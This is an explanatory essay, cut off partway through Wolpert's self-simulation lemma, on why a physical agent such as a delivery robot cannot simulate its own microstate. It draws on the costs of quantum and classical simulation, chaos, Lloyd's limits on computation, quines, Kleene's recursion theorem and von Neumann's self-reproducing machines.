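# Why a system cannot simulate itself in full physical detail and must model itself at a higher level of description

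## What it means for a system to simulate or model itself

A self-model is the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent. People use theirs to plan a week or guess how they will take bad news, and engineers build simpler ones into robots. On one familiar view, an agent made of physical parts could never work out its own behaviour by simulating those parts, so it has to think about itself in simpler terms. Some people go further and hold that these must be mental terms, such as beliefs, goals and choices.

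A delivery robot has to tell a customer tonight whether it will be at her door at noon tomorrow. The answer depends partly on the traffic and partly on what the robot does: which parcels it puts first, whether it stops to recharge, and whether it gives up at a locked gate. Because the robot consists of atoms, a physical simulation could in principle give the answer. It would start with the position and motion of every atom in the robot and in everything that will affect the robot before noon, then apply the laws of physics one small step at a time until it reached noon. (If the laws are partly random, the simulation would give odds instead of a single answer.) No robot does this. Instead, the robot consults a list of errands, a battery gauge and a map, and reports that it intends to arrive by noon. Does it have any alternative to such a shortcut, and does the shortcut have to mention intentions?

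### Microstates, models and levels

The full inventory of the robot's atoms at one moment is its *microstate*, the complete physical state of a system down to its smallest parts. The errands, the gauge and the map make up a *model*. Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, defines an object A* as a model of A, for a user B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. A street map is a good model of a city for a driver but a poor one for a plumber. The definition has to include the user because studying only the map and the city can't show whether the map is a good model.

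In a self-model, the system that uses the model is also the system being modelled. Minsky called a man's model of the world W* and the part of it that represents the man M*. The man can use M* to answer how tall he is, but he can say what kind of thing he is only by describing M*, which requires a model of M*, called M**. Minsky did not expect anyone to find these models in separate regions of a brain or machine, since some of the knowledge is in the machinery that encodes the questions. The distinction is still useful because a robot can use M* to work out where its wheels will be, but needs something like M** to judge whether to trust its own forecasts.

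A *simulation* is a model that one runs step by step to produce the later states of its target. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) describe the process in *When does a physical system compute?* To simulate a system **p**, the user describes **p** abstractly, translates that description into a description of the computer, and sets up the physical computer to match. After the computer runs, the user translates its final state back into a description of **p**, *m*. This is compared with *n*, the description that fits **p** after **p** has run its own course. The simulation is good enough if |*m* − *n*| < ε, where the tolerance ε depends on the purpose. The computer is related to **p** only through these descriptions, so it simulates a model of **p**, not **p** itself. An *exact* physical simulation starts from the full microstate of **p** and allows no difference between *m* and *n*, a far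 stricter standard than engineers require.

The same analysis implies that the robot does not simulate itself just by existing. If it waits until noon, it will reach the right state, but nobody has encoded a question or decoded an answer. Horsman and colleagues deny for this reason that everything simulates itself, though they accept some real cases. A laptop can run a virtual copy of itself, and a pendulum can be used to show how the same pendulum would swing in different gravity. *Self-simulation* here means a simulation whose target includes the machine that runs it.

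Most models leave out most things, but they differ in which ones. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a *level of description* as a system of concepts and categories used to describe or explain the world. The concepts at the physical level are particles, fields and forces, while those at the psychological level are beliefs, desires and other mental states. One way to make this precise is to divide the set of all possible states into classes, with two states in the same class whenever the level's concepts do not distinguish them. For example, "battery at 60 per cent" describes a class that contains an enormous number of arrangements of atoms. A rule that groups microstates like this is a *coarse-graining*. One level is higher than another if its classes are strictly coarser, so that the lower level includes all of the higher level's distinctions and some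 further ones.

Levels in this sense need not fall into a single order. In List's example, biology and geology may both be at a higher level than physics without either being at a higher level than the other. Similarly, a robot that doesn't describe itself atom by atom might describe itself by its circuits, its program, a record of its past behaviour or its goals, and these need not be successive levels.

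### The argument in five steps

With these terms the familiar view becomes an argument that one can check premise by premise.

1. Exact simulation of a physical system takes resources at least comparable to the system itself.
2. An agent is only a part of the world, and it needs its answers in time to act on them.
3. So the agent must model itself in a simplified form.
4. The simplified form that supports reasoning about one's own reasoning describes beliefs, goals and choices.
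5. So an agent that reasons about itself relies on representing itself as having a mind.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the *feasibility claim*, steps 4 and 5 the *mind claim*.

The feasibility claim rests on a lack of machinery and a lack of time. Both are a problem even if the simulation needs only resources comparable to the robot's own. If simulating the robot took as much machinery as the robot contains, the robot would have none left for posing the question or delivering parcels. If each simulated second took one second, the robot would not have a prediction about noon until noon. The size of the shortfall depends on physics and the theory of computation, and it may be larger for some systems than for others. But even from a very large shortfall, we can conclude only that the self-model leaves something out, and we cannot yet tell what it keeps.

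In *Big Picture Part Five*, a blog post about his book *The Big Picture*, the physicist Sean Carroll describes two ways of talking about one person, one in terms of neurons and synapses and the other in terms of people and their experiences, with a map between the two. A reader commented that a human being is too complicated to simulate in practice at the level of physics, and concluded that any program that made useful predictions would have to refer to mental characteristics. Another reader objected that the program would only need to simulate physics as finely as a brain requires, and that cells would probably be fine enough.

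The second reader may well be too hopeful about cells, and he admitted that the hardware is a long way off. His objection still holds, because cells are neither atoms nor beliefs, and ruling out atoms leaves many other levels of description possible. The two readers were arguing about predicting other people, but the point also applies to predicting oneself. Suppose the robot can tell from a log it keeps that it usually sets off late on wet mornings. The log is a simplified self-model that helps with the customer's question, yet it contains no beliefs, goals or choices. A robot that had only this log would support the feasibility claim but not the mind claim.

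The claim about the mind therefore needs a separate premise. Step 4 supplies one by narrowing the subject from reasoning about oneself to reasoning about one's own reasoning. Minsky offered some support for it. He thought that any really advanced problem-solving depends on planning, which involves breaking a problem into parts and deciding how much effort each part deserves. A machine that plans must therefore be able to represent and analyse its own goals and resources, and Minsky doubted that the machinery for this could usefully merge with whatever the machine uses to think about simple objects outside it.

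That is a fairly good reason to expect a planner's self-model to include goals, but a weaker reason to expect it to include a mind. A queue of tasks with time allotted to each represents goals and resources of a kind, but people will disagree about whether a robot with such a queue describes itself as having a mind. The standard is easy to meet under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. It is much harder to meet if a mind requires experience.

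### The size problem for embedded agents

The feasibility claim has a well-known formulation in research on *embedded agents*, which are physical parts of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, is smaller than it, and is made of the same sort of parts.

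Demski and Garrabrant object that the leading theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments could contain it.

Emmy is part of her environment, so to model it in every detail she would have to model herself in every detail, and her self-model would have to be as "big" as the whole of her. Demski and Garrabrant summarize the problem as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They conclude that embedded agents need high-level models, with tables and chairs in them, and they consider it an open problem how an agent should move between such models and more detailed ones. This is only the feasibility claim, since the reasoning about size doesn't require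 Emmy to model herself as a mind.

The argument is persuasive but less tight than it looks, because "big", which Demski and Garrabrant put in quotation marks, has at least two readings. If size is a count of physical parts, a self-model with a separate part for every part of Emmy would be as large as Emmy, so it could not also be one component among others inside her. If size is the length of a description, the conclusion follows less directly, because a short text can specify a large thing. For example, the phrase "a million zeros" is much shorter than the zeros written out.

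Later in the survey, Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might contain the right model of that world, in that it knows the true physics and the initial conditions, and yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. So Emmy could lack the facts, the room to write them all out, or the time to draw conclusions from them.

### Four things that "simulate itself" can mean

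Informal discussion tends to slide between these. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Ask LW*, a poster reported a friend's argument that a physical system can never fully understand itself, because the understanding would have to use the system's own resources. One commenter answered by pointing to programs that print out their own text. Another granted that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution, but added that understanding usually means finding out which parts of a system matter, as the gas laws do for a gas. The two commenters were not really contradicting each other, since printing a text and simulating a body are different feats. For the robot, at least four feats need separating:

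- Holding a description of its own program. The robot's memory contains the complete text of the software that runs it. Atoms do not come into it, and the robot need not run the text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, bears on this case.
- Knowing its own microstate. The robot has a record of the exact present condition of all its parts, including the parts that store the record. The program may stay the same for months, but the microstate changes from moment to moment, and making the record is one of the things that change it.
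- Computing its future before it happens. The robot works out tonight where it will be at noon. This is *self-prediction*, and it comes with a deadline. It also comes with a complication, since a robot that foresees being late may hurry.
- Computing its future eventually. The robot, or a computer inside the world that contains the robot, arrives at the correct state for noon tomorrow after some finite time, however long that takes.

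In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) divides a universe V into a computer N and everything else, W. By his definition, V simulates a universe V′ if, for every starting state of V′ and every time span Δt′, N and W can be set up so that, from some finite time τ onwards, N holds the state that V′ reaches after Δt′. Self-simulation is the case where V′ is V. The definition sets no limit on τ, so a computer that took a thousand years to work out tomorrow's state would qualify. Wolpert treats the time taken as a separate question. He also uses "universe" to mean a possibly coarse-grained part of one, so a simulation that is exact in his sense need not be exact about microstates.

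*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) also examines whether a computer can exactly simulate the universe that contains it. Its simulation is meant to predict future events and must correctly represent the computer's own internal state at any given moment, whereas Wolpert requires only a correct final output. The two works reach opposite conclusions, at least partly because of this difference in requirements.

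The answers differ from one feat to another, and they bear differently on the five steps. Step 2 is about needing answers in time, so the feasibility claim depends on self-prediction. A proof that the robot can store its own program, or that it could finish computing what it does on Tuesday by the following spring, would not affect that claim. A proof that the robot cannot know its exact microstate would not settle whether it can predict where it will be at noon, because a great many microstates put it in the same place.

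## What an exact physical simulation would cost

The delivery robot's customer wants an answer tonight. A physical simulation could supply one only if it needed little enough hardware and time, and both depend on which physics it uses. An exact simulation has to use quantum mechanics, the accurate theory of atoms, and the computation required grows much faster than the number of atoms.

### The quantum cost

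The simplest quantum part is a particle with two states, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down. In classical physics, *n* of these particles are in one definite arrangement, which *n* bits can record. A quantum system can instead be in a *superposition*, a weighted combination of all the possible arrangements. Each arrangement's weight is a complex number called its *amplitude*. Two particles have four arrangements and so four amplitudes, three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ. Describing each particle separately would be much shorter, but this fails when particles are *entangled*. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) explains that an entangled system has a definite state as a whole although its parts do not.

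This doubling soon exceeds the memory of an ordinary computer. According to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese supercomputer LineShine has 22,680 nodes with 576 gigabytes of memory each, about 13 petabytes in total. At 16 bytes per amplitude, it could hold the state of 49 particles, which needs 9 petabytes, but not that of 50, which needs 18. For 300 particles the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These figures are for an arbitrary state. Many natural states have regularities that allow much shorter descriptions, and chemists rely on them, but no known method shortens the description of every state.

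### One second of a brain

The usual argument gives the simulation a head start by making it classical. Each atom becomes a ball with a definite position and velocity, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. For one second of a human brain, the calculation goes like this:

1. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and is mostly water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules of three atoms each, so 1.4 kg contains 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms, or roughly 10²⁶.
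2. The fastest vibrations, those of hydrogen atoms, take about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The simulation has to take much shorter steps than that. With steps of one femtosecond, a second takes 10¹⁵ steps.
3. Updating 10²⁶ atoms 10¹⁵ times makes 10⁴¹ updates.
4. At 100 to 1,000 arithmetic operations per update, the total is 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ operations.

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of today's fastest supercomputers, would need 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ seconds. That is 23 million to 230 million times the age of the universe (13.8 billion years, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds). If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they could run the simulation as fast as the brain itself runs after about 85 doublings, or 170 years. Storing six eight-byte numbers for each atom would also take about 5 × 10²⁷ bytes, which would fill the memory of more than 300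 billion LineShines.

The number of operations per update is the least certain of these constants. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the largest simulations of atoms to date, run on LineShine. Each atom in the simulated material has about 110 neighbours close enough to affect it, so 100 to 1,000 operations per update would allow fewer than ten per neighbour. The published speeds imply roughly 800,000 to 900,000 operations per update. In a test on water, the same program made 6.77 × 10¹⁰ updates a second. At that rate, simulating one second of a brain would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. The usual estimate is therefore too optimistic by a factor of at least 10,000, at least for force calculations of this quality.

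Adding computers lets a simulation handle more atoms, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps. When Chen and colleagues simulated the same 67 billion atoms on ten times as many nodes, the running time fell from 51.1 seconds to 5.7 because each node had fewer atoms to handle. The steps still have to run one after another, since each starts from the result of the one before. Even if a step took only a microsecond, a simulated second would take 32 years. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so it would be hard to make a machine large enough to hold all those atoms run much faster.

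### Small errors that grow

The brain calculation also assumes that someone has measured every atom's position. In many systems, including ordinary liquids, two almost identical starting states soon become very different, which is called *chaos*, or sensitivity to initial conditions. An initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where *t* is time and λ measures how fast nearby states separate. Because the growth is exponential, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the period of accurate prediction by only the same fixed amount.

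Suppose λ is one per picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), which is about right for a simple liquid. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors alone would make the computed positions of individual atoms useless after about 37 picoseconds. Keeping the positions right for a full second would take about 430 billion digits for every coordinate, both in the measurements and in the arithmetic. No instrument could measure that precisely. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing a hydrogen atom's position to within a tenth of its width leaves its speed uncertain by at least 3 kilometres a second. A fully quantum simulation avoids this growth of errors, because the amplitudes follow a deterministic equation that does not magnify small differences between states. But it gives only the odds of each outcome, and it still needs the right amplitudes to start with.

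Whether this matters to the customer depends on whether errors about atoms grow into errors about arrival times. We can predict that a cup of tea will cool even though we can't predict the path of a molecule in it. Small-scale errors matter more in predicting the weather. Neukart and colleagues report an argument by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder that one can't in general ignore what happens over short distances and still get the large distances right. Climate models cannot resolve anything much smaller than tens of kilometres, so their builders use approximations for the missing detail, which they can trust only because they can check them against observations.

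A robot's processor is closer to the tea, because engineers design circuits so that the jostling of atoms almost never flips a bit. The traffic may be closer to the weather. For a brain the answer is less clear, since a nerve cell close to its firing threshold can turn a tiny disturbance into a full signal. Chaos therefore rules out an exact forecast of the microstate, but it does not by itself rule out a useful forecast of behaviour. (Some processes may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method reaches their outcome faster than running them.)

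### What scientists simulate instead

Scientists reduce the computation by leaving things out, and each omission adds an assumption. The first is that the nuclei stay still while the electrons settle. A proton is about 1,800 times as heavy as an electron, so chemists can usually hold the nuclei fixed, solve for the electrons, move the nuclei slightly and repeat. The assumption fails when electrons and nuclei exchange energy quickly, as they do in some reactions driven by light. Most large calculations also replace the electrons' full list of amplitudes with their density in ordinary space, a method called density functional theory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a system of 100 million atoms in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*. That many atoms of water would fit in a cube a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide.

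A *force field* is a formula that leaves out the electrons and gives the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. Using one means assuming that distant atoms hardly matter and that the formula holds in situations its makers never tried. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to quantum calculations by machine learning, then used it to simulate 1.34 trillion atoms of an iron–germanium compound, in a block 3 micrometres long, to see how tiny magnetic whirls form as the material warms. The simulation's speed is better established than its accuracy, because they label the accuracy figures as placeholders awaiting final validation.

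A trillion atoms of water would fill about ten bacteria, so these simulations already include more atoms than a bacterium does, but they run too slowly to follow one through its life. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ steps of a femtosecond. At the speed of the water test, following the atoms of one bacterium from one division to the next would take about 56 billion years, four times the age of the universe. People who model whole cells therefore usually count molecules and apply reaction rates. *Monte Carlo* methods, which *SMC-AI* (2026) extends to four trillion atoms, sample the arrangements that a material is likely to be in. They don't follow the material through time, so they can't predict what it will do next.

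Brain simulations leave out the atoms too. The more detailed ones divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the voltage in each. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, in which every neuron had hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told the news site GeekWire that the model could not yet rewire its own connections and lacked neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. He also warned that a model of this size can run without being complete or accurate.

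*Point neurons* are simpler still. Each is a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, assuming that the cell's shape does not matter. This takes so little arithmetic that the main bottleneck is passing signals between computers, as Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They simulated patches from 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. Feng and colleagues used point neurons to reach the scale of a human brain.

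| What the simulation tracks | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms and their magnetism, iron–germanium (Chen and colleagues) | 1.34 trillion atoms | About 24 seconds per step, or 770 million years per simulated second at one femtosecond per step |
| Atoms, water (Chen and colleagues) | 1 trillion atoms | About 15 seconds per step, or 470 million years per simulated second at one femtosecond per step |
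| Compartments of neurons, mouse cortex (GeekWire) | Nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | At most 32 seconds per simulated second |
| Point neurons, macaque visual cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million neurons, 24 billion synapses | About 15 seconds per simulated second |
| Point neurons, human brain scale (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | About 2,900 seconds for the main run; no simulated time given |

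Leaving out the atoms cuts the computing time from hundreds of millions of years to less than a minute. Neuron-level simulation has also improved quickly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the K computer, an earlier Japanese machine, took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. However, the table gives no simulated time for the run by Feng and colleagues, so readers can't tell from it whether a human-sized network now runs anywhere near the speed of a brain.

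Brain scans set the number of neurons in each region of their network and how strongly the regions connect, but a random number generator chooses the individual synapses, so the network also isn't a copy of anyone's brain. To save memory, the program generates the same random synapses again whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to about a fifth in their tests. This is a sensible approach for studying epilepsy, which was one of their aims, but it would not help somebody predict her own decisions. Her synapses are the result of her own history, and a random number generator cannot reproduce them.

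### The cost in understanding

Even with unlimited computing power, the robot's simulation would reach noon and output only the positions and velocities of more than 10²⁶ atoms. In Horsman and colleagues' terms, the user would still have to translate that final state back into a description that answers the question of whether the robot is at the customer's door.

This is a version of *Bonini's paradox*, named after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself. Feng and colleagues face a mild form of this problem. The output of brain simulations like theirs does not match the signals from brain scanners, partly because scanners measure slow changes in blood flow rather than the firing of neurons. To connect the two, researchers need another model of how firing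 affects blood flow.

The paradox is about understanding, which prediction does not always require. The customer needs only a yes or a no, and a short program could find the answer by searching the simulated street for a robot-shaped cluster of atoms. But if the answer is no, the robot needs to know what to change, and a list of atoms does not show whether the problem was a low battery or a badly chosen route. To find out, the robot needs a simpler description, even if it already has the exact one.

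### What physics allows

A shortage of computing power is an engineering problem if a good enough computer is physically possible. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates how powerful a computer could be. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations a second. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as usable energy, *E* is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimated that such a computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits if it filled one litre.

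Lloyd's operations act on single bits, so adding or multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes hundreds or thousands of them. At a thousand bit operations per calculation, simulating one second of the brain would take 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁷ bit operations, which Lloyd's computer would finish in less than a thousandth of a second. With the updates of Chen and colleagues, which require more computation, it would take about a sixth of a second. The atoms' positions and velocities need about 4 × 10²⁸ bits, which fit easily in the computer's memory. Physical limits therefore don't rule out a classical, atom-by-atom simulation of a brain, though at this precision the simulated paths of individual atoms would diverge from the real ones within picoseconds.

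Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. Its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, and just removing its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives the same speed for a machine of this kind whose parts work in parallel. To hold the brain's 4 × 10²⁸ bits, such a computer would need a mass of about four tonnes, nearly 3,000 times that of the brain, and it would take between four minutes and three quarters of an hour to simulate one second.

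Quantum computers can avoid the exponential memory requirement. The physicist Richard Feynman argued that since nature is not classical, a simulation of it should not be classical either. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which are two-state quantum systems. Three hundred of them can take on the state of 300 particles directly, without anyone writing out 10⁹⁰ amplitudes. The user cannot read those amplitudes, because measuring *n* qubits yields at most *n* bits. Learning the odds of an outcome therefore takes many runs, which is acceptable for most purposes.

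The saving is limited, though. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates how many bits the universe can register and how many operations it can have performed. He concludes that a quantum computer would need at least as many of each to simulate the universe accurately. By the same reasoning, simulating a smaller system in an arbitrary state takes at least one qubit for every two-state part. In practice it takes more, because present qubits are prone to errors and correcting them requires extra qubits.

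### When the target is the simulator

If the target is somebody else's brain, the remaining difficulties are mostly engineering. A larger computer can store the states of more atoms, a faster one finishes sooner, and better instruments improve the starting data, up to the limit set by the uncertainty principle. These difficulties are enormous, but improving the computer doesn't make any of them worse.

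The requirements grow when the computer is part of what it simulates, because a robot that adds a processor to help simulate itself must then simulate that processor too. Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter can be used to estimate the shortfall for a classical simulation. Recording the position and velocity of one atom takes 384 bits, but each atom can store only about one. So if every atom in the robot served as memory, the robot could record about one atom in 400. Simulating each atom would also take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ bit operations a second, while a real atom can perform about 10¹⁵. Even if the simulation fitted in memory, it would run at least 100,000 times slower than the robot. Both ratios are per atom, so they are the same for a robot of any size.

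A quantum simulation could reduce the requirement to about one qubit for each two-state part. That is still not enough for self-prediction, because the simulation would use all the robot's parts and would not run ahead of the robot. The robot would have to describe itself using fewer parts than it has. It might be able to do this without losing detail if its state were regular enough to compress, but the state of a working robot, with its warm motors and constantly changing memory, is unlikely to be that regular. The robot would therefore probably have to leave some detail out of the simulation.

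## Whether a system can contain a complete description of itself

More memory and a faster processor would ease the robot's shortage, but many people suspect there is an obstacle that no hardware could remove. If the robot contained a complete description of itself, that description would have to cover everything in the robot, including the description itself, so it seems nobody could ever finish writing it.

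### The map of England

In his *Supplementary Essay* of 1899, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English ground. Because the map is in England, it has to show itself. This smaller map has to show everything the large one does, including a still smaller map, and so on. If England is 600 kilometres long and the map is 600 metres long, the map on the map is 60 centimetres long, the next is 0.6 millimetres long, and the sixth map would be smaller than an atom.

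Royce did not think this made the map absurd. He wanted to show that a single clear purpose can demand infinitely many things, so that either the purpose fails or an infinite system fulfils it. For a mapmaker with a finite supply of ink, the purpose fails. The same reasoning, applied to the robot, needs four premises:

1. The description covers everything in the robot.
2. The description is in the robot.
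3. Each part of the robot has its own separate part of the description to stand for it.
4. The description has a finite number of parts.

Since the robot also contains wheels, the description would need more parts than it has, so these premises cannot all be true. Royce avoids the contradiction by dropping premise 4, because an infinite collection can be matched one to one with a portion of itself, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. This doesn't help with robots, which have finitely many parts. Premise 3 is also open to doubt. It holds for a map, where each town needs its own dot, but fails for computer programs.

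### A program that prints its own text

Programmers use the name *quine* for a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. This one is in the language Python:

```
text = "print('text =', repr(text))\nprint(text)"
print('text =', repr(text))
print(text)
```

- Line 1 stores some characters under the name `text`. They are a copy of lines 2 and 3, with `\n` marking the break between the lines. Line 1 itself is not among them.
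- Line 2 prints `text =` and then `repr(text)`, which is the stored text as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and `\n` for the line break. The result is an exact copy of line 1.
- Line 3 prints the stored text as it stands, with a real line break. The result is an exact copy of lines 2 and 3.

The program contains 39 characters that describe two of its lines, but no full copy of itself for line 1 to hold. It uses those characters twice, once in quotation marks and once without. Premise 3 fails because the same characters stand for two different parts of the program.

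A longer program could build the same kind of text in its memory without printing it, then count the letters or search them for mistakes. It would need enough spare memory to hold the text, but that amount is finite.

### The recursion theorem

Python has no special gift for this. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that it works in every general-purpose programming language and for every use to which a program might put its own text. Write run(*e*, *x*) for the output of program *e* on input *x*, and let Q(*x*, *y*) be anything that a computer can work out from an input *x* and a text *y*. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is always a program *e* for which

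run(*e*, *x*) = Q(*x*, *e*)

for every *x* on which the right-hand side has a value. In other words, whatever one can do with an arbitrary text, some program does with its own. If Q counts the letters in *y*, then *e* reports its own length.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, sets out a short proof. In slightly different notation it has three steps:

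1. Take any program *t* that expects two inputs, and write its own text into it as the first input. The result is a program that expects only one input. Call it glue(*t*). By construction, run(glue(*t*), *x*) = run(*t*, (*t*, *x*)). Making glue(*t*) is simple text editing, so a computer can always do it.
2. Write a program *k* that takes *t* and *x*, works out the text of glue(*t*), and then computes Q(*x*, glue(*t*)).
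3. Let *e* be glue(*k*). Then run(*e*, *x*) = run(*k*, (*k*, *x*)) = Q(*x*, glue(*k*)) = Q(*x*, *e*).

The proof has the same structure as the Python program. The text of *k* appears in *e* both as data and as instructions, and the complete text of *e* is produced only when *e* runs and joins the two. The proof is known for being easy to check but hard to imagine finding. Kleene told students who asked how he had found it that he just "fiddled around", according to a story that Wolpert repeats.

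The delivery robot can therefore reason about its full program without an infinite regress. It still has no record of its microstate, which changes even as the robot writes the program out.

### Pointing back instead of copying

The same mistake came up in an online discussion among AI researchers. One participant argued that an agent's model of the world can't be exact, since it would have to represent itself, then represent that representation, and so on for ever. A commenter replied that, by this reasoning, something should be wrong with cyclic graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Suppose nearly all the arrows lead outwards, like the branches of a tree, but one leads back to the root. The whole graph fits on a page, even though someone following the arrows could go round for ever.

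The author answered that he could see neither a model nor a world in this example. The complaint is fair, because a graph is a model only if somebody can use it to answer questions. But it is easy to turn Royce's map into one. The mapmaker writes "Here lies this map, at one thousandth of the size of England" at the spot where he would have drawn the smaller maps. A reader follows this note once to find out what the second map shows at a given point, and four times for the fifth map. He can answer any question about a particular level in finitely many steps, though he could never finish drawing all the levels. So a model that points back to itself escapes the regress, as long as nobody has to draw every level.

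The author then proposed that the agent's model can't be exact because the agent is inside the world "and thus smaller". The commenter thought this repeated the same error. Suppose two programs, A and A′, have different texts but always behave identically, and the world is a program W(A′) that contains A′. The text of A may contain the text of W(A′), in which case the agent's text is longer than its world's. A′ can't contain W(A′), because a finite text can't include itself and something more. But an agent that thinks of itself as A can have an exact description of a world in which A′ does everything that A does.

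The commenter granted that Demski and Garrabrant's phrase about modelling the environment "in every detail" is somewhat useful. The phrase seems more important than he allowed, because A and A′ are interchangeable only if behaviour is all that matters. If "every detail" includes the atoms, a robot running A and a robot running A′ are in different microstates, so a description of one is not a complete description of the other.

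Another participant accepted that his model of the world has to contain a copy of itself, and proposed to write it like a quine. He is too small to expand the whole model, so he would expand only the part needed for a given question. He wanted to know which questions he could answer with such a model, and how quickly. Leaving something out of the model also stops the regress. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2018) reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that the brain takes its model of the world, including its self-model, to be reality. The brain then doesn't need to represent the model as a model, but its description of itself is no longer complete.

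### Machines that build copies of themselves

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described a way for a machine to reproduce itself. Wolpert recalls that people in the last century argued that no physical system could make an extra copy of itself without destroying the original.

Von Neumann's machine has a constructor A, which can build any machine from its description, a copier B, which can duplicate any description, and a control mechanism C, which operates both. It carries a tape I that describes A, B and C. According to an interview on Web of Stories, C first gives the tape to A, which builds a new machine. C then gives the same tape to B, which copies it, and C puts the copy into the new machine and separates the two machines. Because B copies the tape, the tape does not have to describe itself, and this avoids a vicious circle.

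The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that the constructor decodes the description, while the copier duplicates it without decoding it. The Python program uses its stored text in the same two ways. Von Neumann noticed that living things seem to work like this too, with the tape doing roughly the job of a gene. He was lecturing in 1948, five years before the discovery of the structure of DNA.

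The tape describes a new machine that is ready to start, not the old machine partway through building a copy. Similarly, a person's genes carry instructions for growing a brain, but not a list of the connections the brain has since formed.

Whether a system can contain a complete description of itself also depends on how it gets the description. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) credits von Neumann with this observation. The paper distinguishes a "passive" self-description, which the system receives from an outside agent, from an "active" one, which it obtains by inspecting itself. A finite system can hold a passive description as a proper part and use it to simulate itself, but in general it can't obtain the same description actively.

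Calude and colleagues give two reasons. The first is computational complementarity, which means that learning one thing about a machine's state may change the state so that another thing can no longer be learned. For example, if the only way to learn what a button does is to press it, one can't also learn what would have happened without pressing it. The second is that no algorithm can always work out the rule behind a sequence of behaviour, since many different rules may fit everything observed so far.

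A delivery robot's manufacturer can give it a complete description of its program by loading the source code on the day it leaves the factory. People have no manufacturer to do this, so the ability to contain such a description is more useful to designed agents than to evolved ones. Even a designed agent has to inspect itself for anything that has changed since delivery.

### The self-simulation lemma

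A program's text is still far short of the complete state of a robot, let alone of everything around it. In the latest version of his paper, from January 2026, Wolpert uses the recursion theorem to cover that case as well. His self-simulation lemma gives conditions under which a computer can work out the complete state of the universe that contains it, with the computer's own state included. The argument runs as follows:

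1. Divide the universe into a computer and its surroundings. At time *t* the surroundings are in state *w*ₜ and the computer is in state *n*ₜ. Time passes in steps, and a rule *g* fixes every later state from the starting one: *g*(*t*, *w*₀, *n*₀) = (*w*ₜ, *n*ₜ).
2. Assume the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, which in this setting means that some program can compute *g*.
3. Assume the *reverse* thesis, that the universe's computer can run any program. The lemma needs a strict form of this, in which the computer's starting state is just the program, and the data come from the starting state of the surroundings. If the program ever halts, the computer's memory ends up holding the output.
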